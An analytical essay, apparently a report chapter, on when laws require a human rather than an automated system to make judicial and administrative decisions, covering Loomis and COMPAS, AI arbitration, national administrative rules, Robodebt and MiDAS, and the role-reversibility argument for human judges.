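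These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July. The rules for systems listed in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

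Pryce's fraud score would probably fall outside point 8(a) even then, because the point depends on a system's intended purpose, and the makers of this one built it to detect benefit fraud. The Act still treats it as high-risk, because Annex III separately lists systems that authorities use to grant or revoke benefits. But once a prosecutor puts the score before a court, it is one more piece of evidence, and the Act does not specify how much weight the judge should give it.

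### National rules for courts

Some national rules are more explicit. Article 15 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October 2025, provides that when courts use AI, the magistrate alone decides how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess the facts and evidence, and what order to make. A judge who adopted a program's view of which witness to believe would arguably break this rule, even if she wrote every word of the judgment herself.

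A Virginia statute that took effect on 1 July 2025 covers criminal justice decisions, including those on pre-trial detention, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole. The official responsible must make each decision, and none may be made without the involvement of a human decision-maker. Officials may still consider a system's recommendation or prediction, and defendants may challenge its use on any ground the law already allows. The statute also covers prosecutors, which a right to a human judge would not. A prosecutor's decision to charge someone like Pryce can do great harm before any judge sees the file.

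In China and Brazil, the rules come from the bodies that run the courts. The Chinese Supreme People's Court issued opinions in December 2022 that allow AI only to assist judges, not to decide in their place, however advanced the technology becomes. The opinions are policy for the lower courts and lack the force of legislation. Farooqui notes that Chinese officials also promote AI as a way to process millions of routine cases. Brazil's National Council of Justice adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. It allows judges to use generative AI as an aid under human supervision and leaves them fully responsible for their decisions. A Brazilian whose loan application a program rejects has no right to a human reviewer, but if she sues the bank, a human judge must decide her case.

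Colombia's rule came from a dispute over a ruling by a judge in Cartagena, who had asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child was exempt from certain medical charges and included the answers in his judgment. In judgment T-323 of 2024, the Constitutional Court held that AI cannot replace a judge in assessing evidence, reasoning or deciding. But it found no violation of due process, because the judge had reached and justified his decision before consulting ChatGPT. The court told the body that administers the judiciary to issue guidelines for other judges.

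All of these rules permit AI-assisted decisions, so courts have to distinguish a judge who used a machine's output from one who deferred to it. The Colombian court did this by asking whether the judge had reasons of his own, an approach an American court had tried eight years earlier.

### State v. Loomis

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin Supreme Court case, the machine's output was a prediction of reoffending. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges on terms that let the judge consider them at sentencing.

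The judge received a background report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from one to ten: pre-trial misconduct, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored as high-risk on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison, but the prosecutor cited them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years' confinement followed by five years' supervision; the maximum was seventeen and a half years.

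Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, claiming that the use of the scores violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He argued that he could not check the scores' accuracy because Northpointe kept its method secret. He also argued that he was entitled to a sentence based on his own case, while the scores described a group of similar offenders, and that the scores improperly took account of his sex. His expert witness told the court that judges did not know whether the program was comparing a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

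The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) points out that the program's developer had said he didn't design it for sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court still allowed its use, by seven votes to none. On accuracy, the court reasoned that Loomis could see his scores, check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with them, and argue that other information proved the scores wrong. This is a weak check, because a defendant can confirm that the police have arrested him twelve times without learning how much those arrests affect his score.

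The court took the complaint about group data more seriously. It quoted the state's corrections department, which acknowledged that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and past failures under supervision would score medium or high for violence even if he had never committed a violent offence. The court said that a sentence determined by such a score might not be individualised, but that a judge who weighed the score with other evidence had more information about the defendant. It rejected the argument about sex because men and women reoffend at different rates, and a program that ignored the difference would misclassify both.

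The court then set limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They may consider the scores when deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, but the scores must not be the determining factor. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any background report that includes COMPAS scores has to warn the judge that:

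- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
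- The program was built for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole.

These limits are difficult to apply. An offender who cannot live safely in the community will usually go to prison, so a judge who uses the score for the permitted question has often largely answered the forbidden one. Loomis's judge had named the risk assessment among his reasons for refusing probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court decided that he had given it "little or no weight", partly because he later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without it. He may have been right, but he had already seen the scores when he passed sentence, and no one could rerun the hearing without them.

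Two justices wrote separate opinions. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" the scores but may not "rely" on them. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to state the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also admitted that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and got few answers, and the court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief. If the state's highest court could not find out how the program worked, a busy trial judge can do little with a warning that its workings are secret.

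*Loomis* leaves the sentence, and almost all control over the score's influence, to the judge. It also requires the judge to give independent reasons, which an appeal court can read. This helps defendants, because a judge who can find no other ground for a sentence will have difficulty writing one down. But it won't catch a judge who found the rest of the file more alarming because she had seen a high score. The Court of Justice of the European Union had better evidence in the SCHUFA case because it could look at how lenders generally treated low scores, while Wisconsin's court looked at one judge's account of one case. Comparing many sentences with the defendants' scores would show much more about whether judges defer to them.

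If Pryce were tried under the *Loomis* rules, the judge could not use her fraud score to lengthen her sentence and would need other grounds for the sentence itself. Pryce would also benefit from seeing the data behind the score, since her best argument is that her brother lives elsewhere.

### Arbitration and consent

Arbitration is a good test of these arguments because the parties agree to give up a public court and choose their own tribunal. If the only reason to require a human judge is to protect litigants, two companies that prefer a machine should be free to waive that protection. Requiring a human even then would need some further justification.

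A few arbitration laws already require arbitrators to be human. The arbitration chapter of France's Code of Civil Procedure, which dates from 2011, allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator, and Spain's Arbitration Act of 2003 also refers to natural persons. Lawyers use that phrase to distinguish people from companies, so these laws probably exclude machines by accident. English arbitration law does not use the phrase, but under section 26 of the Arbitration Act 1996 an arbitrator's authority is personal and ends with the arbitrator's death.

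The American Arbitration Association's "AI Arbitrator", available since November 2025, handles construction disputes between two parties that can be decided on documents alone. According to Meliniotis, the parties submit their claims and evidence, the system summarises each side's case, and the parties confirm that the summaries are accurate. The system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues it, so the award is an AI-assisted decision despite the product's name. A similar service in the EU would count as high-risk under the AI Act if its awards had legal effects for the parties.

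No reported English case deals with a fully automated award, so Meliniotis imagines one. Two parties to a building contract agree that an AI system will decide any dispute, with no human involved. The system orders one of them to pay a large sum, the loser refuses, and the winner asks a court to enforce the decision. Meliniotis thinks the court should reject the claim, however the winner frames it.

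The winner might call the output an arbitral award, but section 26 is an obstacle. The court might even treat the clause as a valid agreement to arbitrate and appoint a human arbitrator. The winner might instead call the output an expert determination, in which the parties agree to accept a specialist's answer, such as an accountant's valuation. This argument is more promising, because English courts rarely interfere with such determinations and allow the parties to appoint a firm instead of a named individual. Meliniotis replies that people did the work in every reported case, even when a firm's name was on the report, and that courts defer to experts because of their professional skill and accountability.

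The winner's best argument relies on the contract alone, without any of these labels. Companies routinely agree to pay interest at a rate tied to the Bank of England's, and nobody asks whether the rate is fit to judge their rights. Meliniotis answers that an interest rate is a fact from outside the dispute, which the contract applies, whereas the AI system weighs the parties' rival claims and decides who is right. He would let a court enforce a settlement that the parties reached after reading the system's output, because they would have known what they were accepting, but he objects to their agreeing in advance to be bound by whatever the output is.

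This distinction is clear, but it may not support the whole argument. Suppose two companies agreed to settle a dispute by tossing a coin. The toss would decide the outcome without anyone hearing the parties or being answerable for the result. If a court would hold them to that agreement, it is hard to see why they may not choose a method that at least takes their documents into account. Meliniotis would have to reply that the state should not enforce something that looks like a judgment when no one is responsible for it.

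Meliniotis's case centres on responsibility. He argues that the state should enforce a decision only if a human author can own it and answer for it, and if the courts can still supervise the process. He does not claim that humans decide better, and he expects machines to become more accurate than many of them. He also does not require reasons, since English law already allows parties to agree to an award without any. The responsibility he requires is fairly limited. Arbitrators are rarely liable in damages for their decisions, but their names appear on the front page of the award, and they face criticism and perhaps fewer future appointments. Meliniotis thinks this is enough for legal purposes because a person can recognise criticism and act differently next time.

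An arbitrator can meet this standard without sharing the parties' risks. If she decides a dispute between two builders, she must be answerable for the award, but she need not risk bankruptcy herself. Meliniotis accepts that human decision-makers are biased, but notes that their biases differ and are spread across many individuals, each of whom must disclose conflicts of interest and can be challenged. A single system used everywhere would repeat the same bias in every case. This argument from human fallibility favors having many judges with different faults, which a legal system could partly achieve by using several independently built programs.

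Meliniotis worries more about a human signing an AI-drafted award than about full automation. An arbitrator who begins with a system's summary has accepted its selection of the delays and notices that matter, and over time she may go from writing her decisions to editing them, and finally to only publishing them. He would allow AI to do clerical work and, at most, to help word conclusions that the arbitrator has already reached on her own. The American Arbitration Association's procedure fails that standard because the human arbitrator sees the dispute only after the system has summarised the arguments, weighed the evidence and drafted the award.

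## When may a public authority decide without a human official?

Public agencies decide far more cases than courts do, and many of their decisions follow fixed rules. Many legal systems therefore let an agency issue a tax assessment or a permit with no official involved, although hardly any would let a machine convict someone. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR allows national law to authorise solely automated decisions if that law includes safeguards.

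Countries set different limits on automated decisions by public authorities. Germany and Finland generally require officials to decide cases that call for individual judgment. French law focuses on whether the agency controls and can explain its algorithm. Italy's highest administrative court requires a human who can check the result and answer for it, and Canada's rules depend on how seriously a decision could harm someone.

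### Cases that call for judgment

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, has the clearest version of the discretion test. It allows an authority to issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. The legal scholars Ludwigs and Velling date the section to 1 January 2017.

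An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose how to act on the facts it has found, such as whether to close a restaurant with a dirty kitchen or only warn the owner. It has a margin of assessment when it applies an open standard and the courts largely respect its view, as they do with the marking of an oral exam. A bill for the broadcasting fee usually involves neither. Under Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, public broadcasters may issue fee decisions automatically if they involve neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

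The boundary exists because legislators grant discretion so that someone will fit the decision to the circumstances. An authority that gives every restaurant the same answer has failed to use its discretion, and German courts treat that failure as a legal error in itself.

But a case can leave no room for discretion and still be hard to get right. Whether Pryce's brother lives with her is a question of fact, and the agency has no choice about what follows from the answer, but its databases have the answer wrong. German law separately requires an authority that uses automatic systems to take account of relevant facts that the person reports and the automated procedure would miss. A bill in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg copied this duty into state law together with section 35a. The duty would help Pryce if she could mention her brother's post before the payment stopped.

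Section 35a also applies less widely than its wording suggests. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, notes that tax and social law have their own rules, which allow full automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authorities decide whether to automate. Housing benefit belongs to social law, so this looser test would apply to Pryce. A dispute about who lives at an address is a good reason to involve an official, but someone has to notice the dispute first.

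Finland's rule has applied since 1 May 2023. Finlex's *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (2023), the official Swedish-language text, allows an authority to decide a case automatically if nothing in it needs case-by-case assessment, or if an official has already assessed whatever does. An official could therefore find out where the brother lives and leave a program to recalculate the benefit. This division of labour is sensible because the official spends time on the one question that the program cannot resolve.

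The program must apply processing rules that the authority has drawn up in advance based on the law. The authority must state in the notice that the decision was automated. Unless the decision grants what the person asked for, she must be able to request a full review by a human, free of charge.

Finnish agencies have added limits of their own. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, uses no learning AI in automated decisions. Finnish Customs does not automate sanctions, and its staff decide some cases that a program could decide, selected partly at random. These spot checks show how the program performs on ordinary cases as well as on the ones people complain about. The patent and registration office, PRH, does not count a decision as automated if the system drafts it and an officer handles it. At least on paper, the new rules would therefore not cover a draft that an officer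 approves without reading.

### Control over the algorithm

In 2018 the French parliament allowed administrative authorities to make individual decisions by algorithm alone. Senators challenged the law, arguing that authorities that did so would give up their power to assess people's situations. The Conseil constitutionnel (2018), France's constitutional court, disagreed. It reasoned that the algorithm only applies rules and criteria the authority has defined in advance, and that the authority must still follow existing law.

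On this view, officials exercise their judgment when they write the rules. That is convincing for a formula that calculates a family allowance from income and the number of children, but less so for a fraud score, because whoever set the threshold in Pryce's case never thought about brothers who collect their post.

The Conseil upheld the law because it came with three conditions:

- The decision must state that the authority used an algorithm, and the authority must explain the algorithm's main features on request. If secrecy prevents an explanation, the authority may not decide by that algorithm alone.
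- The person must be able to appeal within the administration, which may not rely solely on the algorithm when it answers. She can then go to court, and the judge can demand the algorithm's characteristics.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data.

Under the secrecy condition, a French authority could not base an administrative decision solely on a program as secret as COMPAS, the program at issue in *Loomis*.

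The Conseil also limited the use of self-learning systems. The authority must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in terms she can understand, how it applied the algorithm to her. It therefore may not rely exclusively on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. The reasons given for an amendment in the Assemblée nationale cite deep learning as an example of technology that an administration may no longer control or be able to explain.

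This limit allows some machine learning. An agency could train a model on old cases, test it, approve it and then leave it unchanged, so that it would not revise its own rules. But the agency would still have to explain each decision in detail, which is difficult with a large neural network even if it never changes.

The strictest conditions apply only when an algorithm is the sole basis for a decision, so agencies have a reason to describe their decisions as partly automated. A French public report on Vie publique says that court rulings and research have questioned how much humans contribute in those cases. The report also describes complaints that may indicate systemic problems, notably with Affelnet, which assigns pupils to upper secondary schools.

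### A human who can say no

The leading Italian case concerns an algorithm that the education ministry used in 2016 to transfer schoolteachers between provinces. The algorithm sent some teachers far from home even though there were vacancies in the provinces they had asked for, and nobody could tell them why. A regional court ruled for the teachers, partly because the ministry had handed the whole procedure to an algorithm when, in the court's view, computers should only assist officials.

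Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato, reached the same result for different reasons in *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019). The judges thought that the state should generally encourage automation in a procedure like this one, and they saw no reason in principle to limit automation to decisions without discretion. This is nearly the opposite of the German position. Earlier that year, in judgment 2270, the same section of the court had stressed that algorithms were useful for standardised procedures that leave no room for discretion.

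The judges then drew three principles from European law. People must be able to know that an algorithm is deciding about them and to understand its logic. The algorithm must not discriminate. Finally, "non-exclusivity" requires the process to include a human who can check, confirm or refute the automated decision. The court derived it from Article 22 but did not discuss that article's exceptions, so the Italian principle seems broader than its source.

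The judgment leaves unclear how much the official has to do. The court praises procedures that lead directly to a final decision, but it also requires a human contribution to each process. It explains that the decision must belong to the body that holds the legal power, and that this body must be able to verify that the result is logical and lawful. An official who could check Pryce's claim but never opened it might satisfy that reasoning, but probably not the stated requirement for a human contribution. The court did not have to settle the point. It ruled against the ministry because nobody could understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts, which was enough to invalidate the procedure.

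Later Italian courts have kept the requirement. *Le garanzie di conoscibilità degli algoritmi e l’esigenza di assicurare un controllo* (Sforna, 2023) discusses a 2022 judgment from Campania that allows algorithms in administration but requires human control of the procedure. In a 2025 ruling quoted in *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza* (Benelli, 2025), the Consiglio di Stato distinguished algorithmic decisions from algorithms that only support human decisions.

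### Impact on the person

Canada's federal government sorts systems by the harm they could do. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a senior official must complete an impact assessment before a system goes into use. The assessment gives the system one of four levels:

| Level | Likely impact | Typical duration | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
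| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The system alone |
| II | Moderate | Probably reversible and short-term | The system alone |
| III | High | Ongoing and difficult to reverse | A human makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A human makes the final decision |

At the two higher levels, the process must also include specific points at which humans intervene. The head of the department must approve a Level III system before it can operate, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV system.

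An agency cannot avoid the directive by adding an official at the end of the process. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive also covers systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision. The government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments also record every human override of the system and use the records to find problems. Such records would provide the evidence of deference that European law does not require. The final amendments followed on 24 June 2025, and the government's *Progress on AI in government* lists better testing and monitoring among their aims.

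The Canadian approach directs human attention to the decisions where mistakes are worst. Discretion and secrecy don't reliably identify those decisions. The weakness of the approach is that it assigns one level to a whole system, even though the harm from a mistake depends on the person affected. If a payment stops, someone with savings is inconvenienced, but Pryce could lose her home. An agency assessing its own system might choose Level II because it can always restore a payment, and then no official would have to look at her file.

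The United States also regulates federal agencies' use of AI according to its impact. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, applies extra rules to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A system can be high-impact even if a human oversees it. Agencies must provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. They had a year to comply, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements. The memorandum does not require a human to make the final decision. It also dropped a rule from its 2024 predecessor that let people opt out of some AI-enabled decisions in favour of a human where practicable.

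### Does a decision need a mind?

Several Australian statutes avoid the question of whether a computer can make a decision at all by attributing the computer's work to an official. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and it treats each result as the head's own. An official is therefore legally responsible for every such decision, but may know nothing about the person concerned.

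No such provision applied in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court case. A tax officer had entered details into a template system, which produced a letter to a taxpayer named Pintarich. The letter said the tax office would accept about A$839,000, including interest, if he paid by a certain date. The officer did not read it before it went out. Pintarich paid, and the tax office then demanded more interest. He argued that the letter recorded a decision to waive the rest.

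Two of the three judges held that the tax office had made no decision about the interest. In their view, a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter expressed a conclusion, but no official had reached it.

Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with technology, since agencies already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He also thought it would undermine administrative law if an authority could issue what looked like a decision and then disown it because of what had or hadn't been in an official's mind.

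Kerr's argument is the better one for anyone who wants to protect people from agencies. Requiring a human mind allowed the tax office to avoid being bound by its own letter in this case, even though the requirement sounds like a safeguard. The same reasoning could help Pryce by voiding an automatic stop, but it could equally let the agency take back a payment that a computer had granted. People also usually find it harder than agencies do to prove what an official was thinking.

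The royal commission into Robodebt recommended in 2023 that Australia consider a general legal framework for automated government decisions, with clear routes to review. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must disclose the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially assist.

### Two failures: Robodebt and MiDAS

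Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but when people did not supply payslips or other details, the scheme divided the annual figure evenly across the year. If a student earned A$26,000 between July and December and then claimed benefits while she had no work, the formula counted A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those in which she had earned nothing. The agency then told her to repay the benefit.

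When it approved a settlement in 2021, the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

People were involved throughout. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation, but officials went ahead anyway. In the first year, from July 2015, staff did by hand much of what the online system later automated, including the averaging. The government did not admit in court until November 2019 that a debt it had calculated by averaging had no legal basis.

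A rule that an official must approve each debt would have slowed Robodebt. Before automation, the agency had checked about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and by late 2016 it was sending about that many letters a week. But officials who followed the same instructions would have approved the same unlawful debts. The German test would not obviously have stopped the scheme either, because calculating a debt takes arithmetic, not discretion. The French requirement that an algorithm apply only the existing law addresses the fault more directly. A rule that officials must find out what someone earned in each fortnight before demanding money would do so too, whether a person or a computer then calculates the debt.

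Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013 to compare claimants' reports with employers' records. When the two differed, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer checked. If she did not reply in time, the system could find that she had committed fraud. She had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the agency could take the money from her wages or tax refunds.

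The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the system had made with no human involvement, and about 93 per cent were wrong. It also reviewed 31,206 findings in which staff had played some part, and about 44 per cent of those were wrong. The two groups together included more than 34,000 false accusations.

Roughly 13,700 people received a false finding of fraud even though a member of staff had taken part, so some human involvement was far from enough to prevent such errors. The figures do not show that staff halved the error rate by their involvement, because the cases that reached them may have differed from the rest.

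A stricter requirement could have prevented much of the damage. Fraud depends on what someone knew and intended, and a missed questionnaire is almost no evidence of either. Under Finland's rule, an official would have had to assess the claimant's knowledge and intent before a program could finish the case. An official who had to write down why she thought a claimant had lied would often have found she had no reason. At Pryce's agency, writing down the reasons would separate the mistake about her brother from the late report of her wages, the only one of the two that might support an accusation.

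### The reasons behind the rules

Administrative law gives several reasons for involving officials, most of which do not depend on shared fallibility. For example, the principle of legality requires an agency to stay within the powers the legislature has granted. French law therefore forbids an algorithm to make up its own rules. An algorithm that always applied the law correctly would satisfy the principle without an official.

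Discretion gives officials a larger role because it requires attention to circumstances that nobody listed in advance. An official who has lived with relatives or worked irregular shifts may notice more of those circumstances. But her experience is valuable here as a source of knowledge, and the German rule does not take officials' personal experience into account. If a system could weigh unexpected facts as well as a good official, the argument from discretion would be much weaker.

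The right to be heard requires someone to consider what the affected person has to say. The Consiglio di Stato links explanations of algorithms to the EU's right to good administration, which includes a hearing before an adverse decision. Under French and Finnish law, the hearing comes after the decision and cannot be automated. The listener must understand the objection and be able to act on it, neither of which requires the listener to be fallible.

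Responsibility comes closest to shared fallibility, because an official who answers for a decision is open to judgment herself. But the resemblance is limited. The Italian court wants the decision to belong to a public body, and the Australian statute assigns it to a department head who may know nothing about it. Under either arrangement Pryce knows whom to sue, but neither puts anyone in a position like hers. The Italian judges also thought one advantage of automating the teachers' transfers was that it excluded interference through an official's negligence or, worse, malice, and they added in brackets that the official is a "human being".

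## Should those who judge be open to being judged?

A public body can be accountable for an automated decision without facing any of the risks that the affected person faces. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that this is a defect in some decisions, however good the machine is, because in a democracy those who judge should be exposed to judgment themselves.

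Defenders of human judges often say that people catch errors that programs miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson accept such arguments for now, but they ask what would be left of the case for human judges if machines became more accurate and consistent than people. Their answer runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that machines judge at least as accurately and consistently as people do.
2. In a democracy, the people who live under the laws impose them on themselves.
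3. This self-rule covers applying the laws as well as making them, so citizens are collectively responsible for verdicts too.
4. A verdict is an act of self-rule only if both sides can see it as one. The judge must be able to say that "we" have imposed this limit on ourselves and that somebody else happens to be answering to it today. The defendant must be able to say that "we" run the trial and that somebody else happens to be running it today.
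5. They can truthfully say so only if each could have been in the other's place.
6. A machine cannot stand trial or suffer a sentence, so nobody can change places with it.
7. A machine's verdict therefore lacks something valuable that a human verdict can have, even if the two verdicts are identical.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson sum up the thought in the fifth step as "there but for the grace of god". A judge who has that thought may take the decision more seriously, but the argument does not depend on that effect, because Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say role-reversibility has intrinsic value even if it makes decisions no more accurate.

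Henderson and Brennan-Marquez accept that other values can outweigh role-reversibility, and they don't list the decisions that require it. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) refers only to "certain spheres of human judgment", and adds that role-reversibility makes room for mercy. They also don't exclude machines as such, writing that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors and judges once it has robot defendants.

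The first of these limits matters most in practice, because the argument assumes that machines are better at the job. If juries wrongly convicted three defendants in a hundred and a machine only one, keeping juries would mean that two more innocent people lost their good name, and perhaps their liberty, in every hundred trials. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson give a reason to hesitate before replacing juries, but no way to work out how many additional wrongful convictions it would justify.

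### From making the law to applying it

Most supporters of democracy accept that citizens should have a say in making the laws. The claim that whoever or whatever applies the laws must also be subject to them is more controversial. For example, drivers elect the legislators who set speed limits, and a camera records who exceeds them. Few people think the fine is undemocratic just because the camera is not subject to the speed limit.

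The step is more convincing when applying a rule also means deciding what it requires. English courts, for example, judge whether a defendant acted dishonestly by the standards of ordinary decent people. If Pryce reported three weeks of wages late because she was afraid of losing her benefit, somebody has to decide what those standards require of a person in her situation. Parliament left that question open, so whoever answers it completes Parliament's work, whereas dividing an annual income by 26 involves no such decision. German and Finnish administrative law limit automation at a similar point, though for reasons that have little to do with self-rule.

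A critic could reply that citizens may also govern themselves by delegating. If an elected parliament authorised a machine to try fraud cases, citizens would have chosen both the limits it applied and the method of applying them. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson compare citizens in such a system to people awaiting the pronouncements of an oracle. Even if people vote to obey an oracle, it governs them afterwards. The comparison is a little unfair, since a parliament can switch the machine off next year. It is fairer when the machine settles open questions like Pryce's honesty thousands of times a year, because its answers then become the law that people live under, and no legislator has voted on them.

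### The jury of peers

The main example in the 2019 article is the criminal jury. A court picks jurors by lot, they decide one case, and they go home to live under the law they have applied. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say that jurors respond to judging "as humans, not as officials". They argue that role-reversibility explains some of the jury's central features and is among the best reasons to keep it, though they don't claim that anyone invented the jury for this purpose.

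History supports their caution. When Magna Carta promised free men the judgment of their peers in 1215, "peers" meant people of the same rank, and barons wanted other barons to judge them. Role-reversibility requires only that the judge and the judged be equal as citizens. It does not entitle Pryce to a jury of twelve people on housing benefit, but it would give her grounds for complaint if the court kept claimants off the jury. Similarly, American courts treat the deliberate exclusion of Black citizens from juries as a denial of equal protection, and the defendant does not have to show that the verdict was wrong.

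Even juries are only partly role-reversible. In England, anyone who has served any part of a prison sentence in the past ten years is barred from jury service, and American federal courts generally exclude people with felony convictions. If a court jailed Pryce, she could not then serve on a jury herself. Juries also decide few cases. Magistrates deal with most English prosecutions, and most American convictions follow a guilty plea, often after a bargain over which the prosecutor has more influence than any juror.

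### Three kinds of exposure

The claim that a judge "could have been" the defendant has at least three possible meanings:

- Actual exposure: the judge lives under the law she applies, and a court would try her if she did what the defendant is accused of doing.
- Possible exposure: she would have been in the defendant's place if a few contingent events had gone differently. Philosophers call this being in that place in a nearby possible world.
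- Imagined exposure: she can picture herself in the defendant's place.

In *Humility*, Lavine (2022) considers judges who imagine being judged, rather than judges who actually could be. Lavine, a senior Connecticut judge and former federal prosecutor, says he had loving parents, economic security and a great deal of luck. He thinks that if he had been born into another time, place or family, he could have been the defendant standing with his head down. From this he draws a "Golden Rule of Sentencing", that a judge should treat defendants as she would want them to treat her if they traded places. His practical advice is mostly about manner, such as avoiding sarcasm and personal insults and not playing to the crowd.

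Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say in their 2019 paper that it is not enough for those who judge to be able to imagine the same judgment with the roles reversed. A feudal lord could vividly imagine a serf's hunger while remaining exempt from the law that caused it, and his sympathy would not make the manor democratic.

They rely on possible exposure instead, which is open to a counterexample. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) describes a society that picks children at random to be rulers for life, with wide discretion to interpret the law. Everyone could have been either a ruler or a subject, yet the rulers' decisions would hardly count as the community judging itself, because a fair lottery in the past does not make the present arrangement equal.

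Actual exposure is a better test, because it concerns the law now in force. If the lifetime rulers were exempt from the law, they would fail. If they were subject to it, they would pass, but their subjects would still have no chance of judging anybody. The argument therefore seems to require both that the judge live under the law she applies and that people like the defendant have a real chance of becoming judges or jurors. A jury meets both conditions to a fair degree. A professional judge meets the first but often does little to meet the second, depending on who can afford to train as a lawyer and whom the state appoints.

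### Difficult cases

Suppose a white judge from a wealthy family sentences a poor Black defendant for robbery. She is subject to the same statute, so on paper she has actual exposure, but the police may be less likely to stop her, and she could pay for a better lawyer. Possible exposure requires imagining her with different parents, as Lavine does in his own case, and some philosophers deny that a person with different parents would still be the same person. If the test allows changes that large, it is also harder to explain why it excludes a machine, since nobody has said how much may change before the exchange stops counting.

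A juvenile court judge was once subject to the laws for children, and the defendant may one day be a judge. Each can therefore be subject to the law and apply it at different times of life, much as Aristotle thought that citizens should rule and obey in turn. They cannot exchange places at the time of the trial, because the judge is an adult and the defendant is too young for an ordinary jury. Some American communities, however, let teenagers serve as jurors for other teenagers who have admitted minor offences.

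Role-reversibility is harder to apply to immigration courts. States do not deport their own citizens, so a judge who is a citizen is not exposed to the law she applies. A person born abroad could say that the judge was merely lucky in her birthplace, which satisfies the test of possible exposure. But the second step of the argument still fails, because the foreigner never had a vote and the judge can't honestly tell him that "we" imposed this limit on ourselves. As an argument about democracy, role-reversibility therefore gives no clear reason to prefer a human immigration judge to a machine. A defender would have to base the argument on the equality of all people, not just citizens, and then explain why that broader equality must affect who does the judging.

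Official immunity raises a different problem. In 1971 an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, approved a mother's request to have her fifteen-year-old daughter sterilised, with no hearing and without the girl's knowledge. The US Supreme Court held in 1978 that the daughter could not sue him for damages, but he was still subject to the criminal law and to every statute he applied to other people. This kind of immunity weakens accountability. Exempting judges from the law itself would destroy role-reversibility, and democracies mostly avoid doing so.

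The official who handles Pryce's benefit claim may pass the test more easily than any judge. Benefits staff are rarely rich, and after a redundancy or a divorce one of them could be filling in the same form. But the official has to decide where Pryce's brother lives, and her answer does not complete the law as a finding of dishonesty does, so the third step hardly applies.

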